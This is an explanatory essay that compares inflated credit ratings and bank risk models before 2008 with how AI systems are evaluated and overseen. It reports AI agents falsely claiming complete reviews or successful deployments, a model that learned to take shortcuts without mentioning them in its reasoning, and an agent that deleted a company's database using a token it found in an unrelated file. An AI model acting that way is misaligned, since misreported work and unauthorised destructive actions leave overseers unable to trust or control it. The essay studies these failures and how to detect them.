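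Griffin and colleagues could see both agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs. On the same deal, the agencies' default probabilities differed by 30% on average and their default correlations by 57%. Yet when both agencies rated a tranche and at least one gave it AAA, the other did too in 96.3% of cases, weighted by the money in each tranche.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's reached agreement by departing from their models. When Moody's model supported 10% more AAA debt than Standard & Poor's model, Standard & Poor's went about 7% above its own model's figure. When Standard & Poor's model was more lenient by the same margin, Moody's went about 3.5% above its own. The two agencies didn't discuss deals directly, but bankers could tell one what the other was likely to accept.

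After the crash, the agency that had originally judged a CDO's assets to be riskier tended to downgrade it more. The matching AAA ratings had concealed a real disagreement between the agencies. An investor who treated the two ratings as independent opinions made the same mistake as a company that counts similar AI models as separate checkers. Griffin and colleagues warn that more competition between agencies could make ratings worse unless regulators add safeguards.

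### JPMorgan's new risk model

A bank that measures its own risk can change the measure without persuading any outsider. In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, was building a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. In January the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit and pushed the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million.

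Chief executive Jamie Dimon and the chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit, though the office could have reduced the position instead. At the end of the month the office adopted a new value-at-risk model, which roughly halved its reported risk.

JPMorgan's Model Review Group had approved the new model. The bank's internal task force later found signs that the group had hurried its review under pressure and may have been too willing to overlook operational flaws. The model's developer had never built a value-at-risk model before, and staff ran it by copying data between spreadsheets by hand.

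One formula in the spreadsheet measured how far a rate had moved by dividing the change by the sum of the old and new rates, by mistake, instead of their average. If a rate rose from 90 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10% (20/200) instead of 20% (20/100). The error halved every movement and made the portfolio look less volatile than it was. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that the bank blamed it for part of its $6 billion loss.

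In May 2012 JPMorgan went back to the old model and restated the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. Managers had had plenty of warning from other measures. The Senate subcommittee that criticised the rating agencies also investigated this loss and counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels from January to April. Managers largely ignored the breaches or raised the limits.

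The bank had maintained that the old model overstated the risk, and new banking rules gave it another reason to update its models. The mistake in the formula was presumably an accident, but because it halved the reported risk, the traders had no reason to look for it. They would have looked for an error that doubled the reported risk, because it would have stopped them from trading.

CDO designers adapted to ratings more openly, by changing the product. The agencies' software let them keep altering a deal until it passed. Benmelech and Dlugosz cite the view that Moody's diversity score, which rewarded a mixed pool, led CDO managers to buy securities from other sectors. The two infer that rating models helped determine which securities existed. A statistic becomes less reliable once people use it to control behaviour, a problem economists call Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart.

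### Private tests before a public ranking

AI developers design, run and publish many of the tests of their own models, so they often don't need to pay an outside evaluator. Payment matters more in plans for outside oversight. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes requiring AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators supervised by governments, and cites the rating agencies as a warning. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) points out that private auditors do poor work when they share conflicts of interest with the companies they audit.

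A developer can also choose which results the public sees. Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking that began at the University of California, Berkeley, shows users answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. Their votes give each model a score, as wins and losses do for chess players. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies could privately test many variants of a model there and publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

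Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. If the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten will be about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model and got scores 17 points apart, so errors of this size are realistic.

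Developers also got training data from the ranking. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from its users, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had received 30% between them. In an experiment, training on such data improved a model's results on similar questions by up to 112%. Because this training changes the model's behaviour, it would raise the model's score even if developers had to publish every test and could not choose among the results.

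LMArena, which runs the ranking, replied that any developer could request private tests and that it published scores only for models the public could use. It also objected that the paper's simulations treated variants as equally good when some are better. Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking.

This reply is partly right, because the effect of a lucky start fades as a released model collects new votes. But if a developer picked a variant because voters liked its style, that advantage remains, and the score partly reflects how well the developer knows the voters' tastes.

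In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had tuned for conversation, reached second place in LMArena's ranking. The public version later entered at about 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference between the versions clearer, and it changed its rules to prevent such confusion. It rejected the paper's proposal to publish scores for unreleased models but was open to changing how often each model appears. LMArena has since become a company, and in September 2025 it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Some of the companies whose models it ranks can now also be its customers, though that doesn't show that payment affects the ranking.

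### Google's accidental penalty

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning too. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

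Someone who counted shortcuts in the written reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. Training reinforces whatever earns a better score, and the model could avoid a penalty on its reasoning either by no longer taking the shortcut or by taking it and leaving it out of the text. The model could learn to omit the shortcut without intending to deceive.

Google cites the accident to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The percentages come from a single training run and may not apply to other models. In the finance cases, the banks wanted good ratings and JPMorgan's traders wanted room to trade, but nobody at Google was trying to make the model's reasoning look better than its behaviour.

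### Would honest raters have done better?

The case against the agencies can be overstated. If the available data could never have supported an AAA rating, as the impossibility argument holds, then analysts with no conflict of interest would have failed too. Crawford (2010) argues in *CDO Ratings and Systemic Instability* that the flaw most directly responsible for the crisis lay in rating CDOs made from the tranches of other securities. Post-crisis reforms addressed several causes of inflated ratings but not this one, so Crawford proposed capping the ratings such CDOs could receive.

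Benmelech and Dlugosz also put much of the blame on models that underestimated how often borrowers would default together. Two specialists had warned in 2003 that common models ignored how economic shocks affect many borrowers at once. They suspected that model error explained more of these securities' apparent value than investors would like to admit.

Corporate bonds support this view. Companies paid for those ratings too, but the downgrades were smaller, so payment by issuers is evidently not enough to ruin a rating. In the recession of 2001 and 2002, the agencies downgraded 30% of corporate bonds, but by an average of only 1.8 notches, or steps on the rating scale. The average downgrade of a structured security in 2007 and 2008 was about five notches.

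Griffin and Tang's results also suggest that pressure from issuers explains only part of the error in the ratings. If the agency had followed its model and its own standards, it would have rated the average AAA tranche BBB, which is still investment grade. Most of the AAA-rated CDO bonds from 2006 and 2007 ended up as junk, so much of the error would have remained.

Pressure from issuers is hard to separate from model error because issuers choose which agency rates their securities. If several honest agencies make different mistakes, the one that underestimates the risk gets the business, and its competitors must either relax their standards or lose customers. To get the ratings right, honest analysts would have needed both better models and a way to stay in business while using them.

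### When reputation keeps a judge honest

The usual defence of issuer-paid ratings is that an agency sells credibility and would be foolish to waste it. This is a reasonable argument, and a simple calculation shows where it applies. Let g be the extra profit an agency can make each year by inflating its ratings, q the yearly chance that its customers find out, and R the value of the reputation it would then lose. Inflation pays if

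g > q × R

If g is $50 million and R is $1 billion, honesty is more profitable as long as the chance of discovery is above 5% a year. Careless ratings of ordinary bonds may soon become obvious, because some companies default every year. But if securities fail only in a once-in-30-years crisis, the yearly chance of discovery is only about 3%, so the agency makes more money by inflating the ratings. The staff who earn bonuses from the deals may also have left before the crisis comes. Economic models of rating agencies contain a similar trade-off, and Griffin and colleagues note that even in theory, reputation isn't always enough to keep an agency truthful.

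Rating agencies lost a lot of business when the market for new CDOs collapsed. Investors abandoned the whole product, so even an agency that had been stricter than its competitors would have lost this business.

A misleading claim can damage an AI developer's reputation sooner when users can check it themselves. People who downloaded Llama 4 noticed within days that it behaved differently from the version in the ranking, and Meta had to answer public criticism. They would have had much more trouble noticing that a model took shortcuts without mentioning them.

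## What AI-written summaries leave out, and how people read them

Part of the fourth premise of the argument from finance to AI is that readers stop checking what a label is based on. Readers could easily see that an AAA rating didn't describe the underlying mortgages, but the label on an AI agent's work is often a page of fluent text, written by the agent or a second model, with enough detail to be mistaken for evidence. The danger depends on how often such texts are wrong and whether their readers would notice.

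### Four faults in a summary

A summary can leave out a rare item, drop a qualification, average over unlike cases or misreport what somebody did. Four invented examples show the difference:

| Fault | What happened | What the summary contains |
|---|---|---|
| Omission of a rare item | An agent paid 2,000 invoices, one of them twice | "Paid all 2,000 invoices" |
| Loss of a qualification | A backup worked in a test with nobody using the database | "The backup works" |
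| Averaging over unlike cases | An assistant answered 99% of questions in English correctly but only 70% of those in Welsh, which made up 5% of the total | "98% of answers correct" |
| False report | An agent ran half of the tests | "All tests passed" |

Someone who checked each sentence against the record would quickly find the false report and probably the lost qualification. They would miss the double payment, because no sentence mentions it, and the trouble with Welsh, because the average is correct.

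### Conclusions broader than the evidence

Lost qualifications are easiest to count in summaries of scientific papers, because researchers usually state the limits of their findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether the summaries turned a finding about the people in a study into a statement about a whole group, the past tense into the present, or a description into a recommendation.

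One trial found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. The summary left out the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the length of the trial.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion of this kind. When the researchers asked only for a summary, the number rose to 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3 70B. The differences between the Claude models' summaries and the abstracts were not statistically significant. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, with DeepSeek's count rising from 46 to 87.

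Experts did better than the models in a comparison of summaries of 100 full-length medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee took the experts' summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, and found that the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

The test measures grammar, though, so it exaggerates the harm. A summary counted as too broad if it stated that coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats when the original had "did not", but that would mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not check whether the broader conclusions were true. All ten models are now old, but most of the newer ones in the study did worse than their predecessors, so there was no reason to expect the problem to disappear by itself. *Generics in science communication* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Language models rated unqualified general statements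 more highly than both laypeople and scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 preferred them for reporting science, whereas people did not.

In a related test of models from 2026, *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined long reports that AI systems wrote from many sources to answer a question. It calls a conclusion "smoothed" if the cited sources support part of it but the whole is stronger or broader than the evidence. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for anything that limited or contradicted it. A judge model then gave a score from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The ranges below cover four sets of questions.

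| System | Conclusions with material smoothing (3 or more) | Conclusions with severe smoothing (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| QUEST | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| DR Tulu | 59–69% | 7–13% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

The gaps between systems are more informative than the percentages themselves, because a determined search for counterevidence will find some limit to almost any conclusion, and because an AI model assigned the scores. Gemini Deep Research did worst, although it produced the longest reports and drew on two to five times as many documents as the two GPT models. A reader who judged the reports by their length and footnotes could easily have trusted it most.

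### Agents' accounts of their own work

The person in charge of an agent often has only the agent's own account of its work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable these accounts are. They gave 12 models five review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. The files were short enough for every model to take in all of them at once.

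The researchers then used the transcript to work out which files the agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. They had also planted defects in the files to see whether the agent missed problems when it skipped one.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32%) | 32% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 (13%) | 77% |
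| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 (19%) | 42% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 (36%) | 58% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 68% of the runs, and in 80% of those runs their report was misleading. The agent admitted a gap in 152 runs, and only 37% of the other runs covered every file. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

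Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding, because simpler ones did not reliably produce false reports. Their rates apply to long, tedious reviews and would overstate how often false reports occur in short jobs. Stronger models had the problem too. In a separate experiment with six models, agents opened more files when they had to share the work with subagents (helpers they start themselves). But when a review was still incomplete, their reports did not disclose this 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

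The researchers suspect, but did not test, that training rewards models for appearing to finish a task, much as Google's accidental penalty gave a model an incentive not to mention shortcuts in its reasoning. OpenAI had blamed a similar cause for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

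Evidence from ordinary use shows the same problem at a lower rate. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. One was a miscount of 14 unfinished tasks when there were ten, but 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. Fixing such a problem was quick, taking a median of three more messages from the user and under six minutes of the agent's time, but these figures cover only the cases that somebody noticed.

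Developers' own tests show progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it has completed a task. According to Digital Applied's (2026) review of the card for the earlier Claude Fable 5, that model gave dishonest summaries of coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

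These figures are hard to reconcile with tests by Smyth and colleagues, in which Fable 5 skipped files in 53 of 100 runs and gave a misleading report in 40 of those 53. The most likely explanation is that the two tests measure different things. A model can learn to describe a coding session honestly and still overstate how much of a long file review it has done. A customer who saw only the 4.6% figure could not know this.

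*AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, found nine final reports that were contradicted by the records, and all nine claimed success. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure. A manager with little time can therefore mostly trust admissions of failure and concentrate on checking claims of success.

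All these rates depend on who did the checking. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, points out that the evidence against agents' reports comes almost entirely from expert reviewers or a single AI judge. Smyth and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using only the tool records to determine which files an agent had opened, but they still relied on an AI judge to decide whether the report was misleading.

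### A false report and a harmful action

In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent pushed a fix to a live service and reported that the new version was "deployed and healthy". The health check behind this claim was real, but it was for an older version. Later checks found that the old software was still running and the new build had not yet started. Anyone who relied on the report would have believed that the problem was fixed.

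*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes the best-known agent accident of spring 2026, in which an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Jeremy Crane, the founder, had given a routine task to a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a mismatch between login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. To do this, it used an access token it had found in an unrelated file, which turned out to allow deletions anywhere in the company's account. The deletion erased the database and its backup in nine seconds.

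The harm in this case came from the agent's action, not its reporting. Aquino mentions no false report by the agent, and Crane soon learned of the damage from text messages about failing systems. An accurate summary would have come too late to help. A confirmation step or a token with fewer permissions could have prevented the loss, so better reporting can't replace limits on what an agent can do.

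### Why people approve what they have not checked

Many companies rely on a person to approve an agent's actions or review its results. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this often fails because the job is too demanding. The reviewer has to keep track of the agent's plan, tools and earlier actions while text arrives faster than anyone can read it. The agent also keeps asking for permission, and after enough harmless requests the reviewer stops paying attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

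People under this pressure look for shortcuts. In research the paper reviews, users treated fluent writing and citations as signs of accuracy. Experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both assumptions are usually reasonable, which is why people keep making them.

For decades, psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice instead of thinking the matter through. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) traces the idea to a 1999 paper by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. In their simulated flight task, people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid didn't report, and they followed its wrong advice even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it. Readers of AI summaries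 can likewise overlook what a summary omits and believe what it gets wrong.

Expertise does not remove the effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Aquino cites a more recent study from the Wharton School, in which people with access to AI tended to accept its answers with little scrutiny and felt more confident, even when the answers were wrong. In another recent study Aquino cites, managers were less likely to review a document carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had produced it.

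Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem may get worse with time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that operators get less practice as a machine does more, so they are least prepared when it fails. Developers may also train new models on users' approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will produce more confident, easily skimmed text.

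One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Their paper is a review that argues for a position, and they describe some of the evidence on lost skills as early. The evidence that people over-rely on automated advice is older and stronger.

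### Rules that accept a label in place of analysis

Investors before 2008 had another reason not to check the loans behind a rating, because regulators often accepted the rating itself. From 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission used ratings to help set how much capital American brokers had to hold against their bonds. Later rules used ratings to limit what money-market funds could buy. A firm that bought a AAA tranche met such a rule whether or not it had studied the loans, so paying analysts to study them gave it no advantage under the rule.

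The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered federal agencies to replace references to credit ratings in their rules with other standards of creditworthiness. Investors could still choose to rely on ratings, but ratings no longer had the same official status as a substitute for analysis.

Rules on human oversight of AI can create a similar incentive. If a policy requires a person to approve an agent's action, a click satisfies it whether or not the person understood the action. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites the researcher Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies for government algorithms work as rubber stamps in practice. The European Union's AI Act is stricter, requiring overseers to be able to interpret and override a system's output and to stay alert to automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks barely address whether a person can realistically do this at every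 decision.

### Which remedies have measured effects

The strongest evidence is for having a second model compare the report with the transcript. Yang and colleagues built a tool for this, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It checks each claim in a report for the kinds of error the team had found in real sessions. On 2,356 claims from 409 reports, they compared it with the same model given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims.

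| | One-line request | FaithDetector |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 60% | 87% |
| Accurate claims wrongly flagged | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Discrimination ratio | 2.4 | 7.5 |
| Unfaithful claims among those that passed | 9.8% | 3.3% |

A discrimination ratio of 7.5 is far too low to support a guarantee about catastrophic risk, but it is a large improvement that requires only some computing time. The tool checks only claims that the report contains, so it cannot find omissions. The same team built the detector and annotated the test reports, so the reported results may be somewhat better than other users would get.

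Links from each claim to its source make this kind of checking possible, but they help little if nobody follows them. The reports that Singha Roy and colleagues tested contained many citations but still overstated their evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, so a link does not show that the model had read the page. Links could also make readers less careful if they take citations as a sign of accuracy.

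A model could also state its confidence in each claim, but this helps only if the stated confidence is accurate. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 gave a confident answer when it was unsure. Asking a model to be more careful is not a reliable fix either, because the instruction to avoid inaccuracies backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's test.

Smyth and colleagues asked agents to state the scope of every review, but the agents disclosed what they had skipped in only about a fifth of the incomplete reviews. The study had no comparison group without the request, so the request's effect is unknown. A company does not have to rely on the agent for this information. The researchers' software used the transcript to identify which files an agent had never opened, and a company could attach the same list to every report.

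The best-tested remedy for readers is to decide first and then look at the AI's advice. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which this reduced over-reliance, but people preferred and trusted the designs that didn't require it. The method also suits a single judgement, such as a diagnosis, much better than a report on 300 steps that the reader has not seen.

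Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. This would let a company directly measure how carefully its staff are reading. They warn that managers could misuse the results to judge employees, and they do not report testing the method with agents.

They also recommend checking summaries against the raw logs. A small random sample can show whether summaries are generally trustworthy, but it will probably miss a rare disaster, by the same arithmetic as for a clean test record. Suppose that 37% of an agent's reports contain an unfaithful claim, as in Yang and colleagues' sample, and that the person checking recognises such a claim on sight. Checking five random reports against their transcripts would then reveal at least one about 90% of the time. If one run in 10,000 is catastrophic, reading 100 random transcripts gives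 only a 1% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance would require reading about 30,000.

### The case for AI summaries

The alternative to a flawed summary is often no review at all. Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000 runs a day and each transcript takes 20 minutes to read. Reading them all would take 333 hours a day, the work of about 42 full-time employees. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes it as impossible for a person to approve each action an agent takes on a long task.

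Two reviewers can read 48 transcripts a day, or about 960 summaries at one minute each. If ten of the 1,000 runs are harmful, reviewers reading transcripts will see about one of them every two days. Reviewers reading summaries will find nearly two a day, even if the summaries reveal only a fifth of the harmful runs. Summaries are the better use of their time as long as they reveal more than about 5% of the harmful runs, which is a low threshold.

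If the summaries consistently leave out one kind of harm, the reviewers could read them for years without learning of it. If one run a day involves that harm, two people who read only randomly chosen transcripts would find their first case after about three weeks on average.

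## What exposed hidden risk in finance

Before 2008, the banks that packaged mortgages paid outside firms to compare some of the loan files in a pool with the lender's rules, a check similar to reading a random sample of transcripts. In 2006 and 2007, the largest of these firms found that more than a quarter of the loans it read broke the rules, and the banks bought many of those loans anyway. The investors who later bore the losses did not hear about it.

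Other people found the same weakness by studying loan data, repricing securities every day or working inside a lender. How much their findings helped depended on who learned of them and whether those people had to respond.

### Inspecting the loan files

The largest inspection firm was Clayton Holdings. Vicki Beal, one of its senior vice-presidents, explained the work to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (*Testimony of Vicki Beal*, 2010). The bank chose a sample, generally 10% to 20% of the pool. Clayton's staff checked each file against the lender's guidelines and the law, and graded it. The seller could raise a failing grade by supplying missing documents, or the bank could waive the failure and buy the loan anyway.

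Clayton reviewed about 911,000 loans between the start of 2006 and the middle of 2007. HuffPost and HousingWire's *Rating agencies disregarded mortgage quality risks, former Clayton exec says* reported the results that the commission received:

| Result of the review | Share of loans reviewed |
|---|---|
| Met the guidelines | 54% |
| Missed them, but had other strengths that made up for it | 18% |
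| Failed, and the bank did not waive the failure | 17% |
| Failed, and the bank waived the failure | 11% |

Banks thus waived 39% of the failures, or 100,653 loans out of 255,802.

The uninspected loans mattered more. Suppose a bank is buying 10,000 loans and has a random 1,000 of them inspected, with results that match these averages. About 280 fail, and the bank waives 110 and rejects 170. About 2,520 of the 9,000 uninspected loans would also have failed, but they all stay in the pool. The inspection has removed 6% of the failing loans and lowered their share of the pool from 28% to 27%. In the last months of the boom, some samples were as small as 5%. However, banks sometimes picked the loans that worried them most for inspection, and the uninspected ones would then have been somewhat better than in this example.

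A failing grade also did not necessarily mean that a loan would default. Beal's examples range from a stated income that was implausible for the borrower's job to a credit score of 640 where the guidelines required 650. HousingWire goes too far in calling all the loans that missed the guidelines "bad loans". But Clayton did not check whether documents were genuine, so a fraudulent loan could pass.

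Clayton earned a fixed fee per loan whatever it found, so it did not have the rating agencies' conflict of interest. But its reports belonged to the bank that ordered them. Beal knew of no exception reports going to investors or rating agencies, and believed that the prospectuses did not mention Clayton's work. The banks used the findings mainly to negotiate. Keith Johnson, Clayton's former president, told a hearing of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010) that banks used them to bargain down the price of a pool, and that sellers resubmitted rejected loans. A bank could therefore buy weak loans at a discount and sell securities backed by them to investors who did not know about the discount.

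Johnson also said that Clayton had met the three big rating agencies several times in 2006 and 2007 to offer its data, without success. Naked Capitalism's *Rating Agencies, the Subprime Blame Game and Fishy FCIC Testimony* (2010) questions this account because blaming the agencies, an easy target, could divert attention from others. Clayton was trying to sell the agencies a service, and they may have turned it down for ordinary commercial reasons, but they went on rating the pools without the data.

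Some lenders silenced their own inspectors. *All In*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report, describes New Century, once the second-largest subprime lender in the United States. When its quality assurance staff reported severe errors in the loans, a senior executive recommended removing their results from the statistics that tracked loan performance. The company later dissolved the quality assurance department. Its internal auditors rated the loan production department "unsatisfactory" in seven of nine reviews, and an executive cut the auditors' budget.

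### Investors who bet against the loans

Some of the evidence was public. Issuers of certain mortgage securities filed tables with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that listed every loan. One table from late 2006 begins with a $172,000 loan on a second home in Keystone, Colorado, to a borrower whose stated income the lender had accepted without verifying it. A patient reader could count the similar loans in the pool.

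Few investors read the disclosures. *Protecting Financial Markets* (Schwarcz, 2008) considers the possibility that disclosure was adequate and investors failed to read or understand it. Besides ratings, they may have relied on the seller's own stake. Banks customarily kept part of the riskiest layer of a CDO to show their confidence in it. Schwarcz calls the result "mutual misinformation", because buyers were reassured by confidence that turned out to be mistaken. Reading the disclosures would not always reveal the risk either, since a dishonest seller could in theory hide bad assets in a pattern that no buyer had the computing power to find.

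The investors who did study the loans could profit from what they found by buying credit default swaps. The buyer of a swap pays a yearly premium and receives compensation if a particular security fails. In 2005 Michael Burry, who ran the hedge fund Scion Capital, began buying swaps on subprime securities he had chosen by reading their prospectuses. John Paulson's fund made a much larger bet of the same kind in 2006, concentrating on BBB tranches.

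Suppose that a swap on a BBB tranche cost 2% of the insured amount a year. Three years of premiums would cost 6%, and the swap would pay 100% if the tranche became worthless, so the bet was worth making if the chance of that was above about 6%. Such a tranche became worthless at mortgage losses of about 8%, well above the consensus forecast. Burry and Paulson only had to find that losses of 8% were more likely than the premium implied, and the potential payout was large enough to make studying loan data for months worthwhile.

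At first, the bets increased the hidden risk. Each buyer of a swap needed a seller, and banks found sellers by creating "synthetic" CDOs, which contained swaps instead of loans. Investors in these CDOs took on the risk of mortgages that others owned, so losses on one set of mortgages could fall on several sets of investors.

Warnings were easier to dismiss when no one had bet money on them. At the end of 2006 the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer group, forecast that one in five subprime mortgages would fail. Its representative, Gordon (2010), told the inquiry commission that the Mortgage Bankers Association had called the group "wildly pessimistic". Lenders and investors could ignore the forecast without immediately losing money.

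The fame of Burry and Paulson makes this kind of detection look more reliable than it is. If 100 analysts each predict a different disaster and each has a 5% chance of being right, about five will be right, and journalists and official inquiries will interview those five. The other 95 may have worked just as carefully. Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst, became famous for warning in October 2007 that Citigroup was short of capital. In December 2010 she predicted 50 to 100 or more sizeable defaults by American cities and counties, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and nothing close to that happened. An investor who bought protection after every such warning would have paid many premiums for protection that never paid out.

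### Goldman's daily prices

Goldman Sachs learned of the danger from its own accounts. It marked its holdings to market, valuing them every day at the price they would currently sell for and recording the change as a profit or loss. In *Testimony by David A. Viniar to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*, Viniar, the firm's chief financial officer, said that this covered almost everything the firm owned and that he read the figures every day.

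Truthout's *Goldman Didn't Tell SEC About Mortgage Moves for Months* reports that Goldman's mortgage business had reported losses for ten days in a row when Viniar called a meeting on December 14, 2006. Such a run is suggestive but proves little. If gains and losses were equally likely and each day was independent, a trading desk would still have about an 11% chance of at least one such run in a year of 250 trading days. Viniar testified that the meeting reached no definite conclusion about where the market was heading. The managers decided to get "closer to home", meaning to reduce the firm's exposure to housing in either direction, and they began selling and hedging.

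The Senate subcommittee's 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that Goldman went well past a neutral position, twice building and profiting from large net short positions, which gain when prices fall. The first peaked at about $10 billion in February 2007. Viniar denied that the firm had bet against the market, and pointed out that residential mortgages had brought in less than $500 million in 2007, about 1% of its net revenue. He and the subcommittee disagreed about Goldman's intentions, but neither disputed that falling daily prices led to the decision.

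At first, the same prices did little to help anyone outside Goldman. In a December 2006 email, Viniar wrote that the firm should "be aggressive distributing things" because the market was likely to get worse. The inquiry commission's *AIG/Goldman Sachs Collateral Call Timeline* (2010) shows that between April and June 2007 Goldman was trying to sell part of a CDO called Timberwolf to an investment fund. During those months, Goldman's managers were discussing large cuts to the value of their own CDOs. Goldman did not publicly disclose its change of direction until September 2007. Its clients were professional investors, and Viniar said they had found the prices attractive.

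Goldman's low prices spread when other firms had to use them. In May 2007 Goldman sent valuations to two hedge funds run by Bear Stearns, reportedly pricing some of their securities at 50 to 60 cents on the dollar. In June the funds revised their April loss from 6% to 19%, and by the end of July they were bankrupt.

Daily pricing did not protect Goldman indefinitely. In 2008 Goldman lost money on its mortgage holdings because the market tended to move against them.

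### The cash calls that exposed AIG

AIG, the insurer that many banks relied on, had no such daily reckoning. Its Financial Products unit had sold credit default swaps on $78 billion of "super-senior" CDO tranches, which rank above ordinary AAA ones. Andrew Forster, an executive there, told the inquiry commission that in July 2005 he had started to question the unit's modelling of some of these deals. He also described how the unit left the business (Forster, 2010). It wrote few new swaps after early 2006 but kept the old ones.

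The collateral clause in those swaps turned out to matter more than the default risk. It required AIG to hand over cash as security if the market value of an insured CDO fell far enough, even if the CDO was still paying in full. If AIG had insured $1 billion of a CDO and the CDO's price fell to 85 cents on the dollar, AIG could have to hand over up to $150 million at once, depending on how large a fall the contract allowed first.

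On the evening of July 26, 2007, Goldman employee Friedman told colleagues in *$2bn margin call with AIG Financial Products* (2007) that the bank had about $23 billion of this protection and was about to demand cash. Goldman demanded $1.8 billion the next day. Forster complained in a recorded call that the demand had come "out of the blue". Within a week, Goldman cut it to $1.2 billion because it had used dealers' buying prices instead of the midpoint between their buying and selling prices. In August AIG paid $450 million, and the two firms agreed that the rest remained in dispute.

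By November they were far apart. The timeline sets Goldman's valuations beside those of other dealers and of AIG's own model, in cents per dollar of face value:

| CDO | Goldman | Another dealer | AIG's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke Funding | 70 | 85 | 99.81 |
| Ischus CDO II | 55 | 90 | 99.92 |
| Altius II Funding | 87.5 | 85 | 100 |
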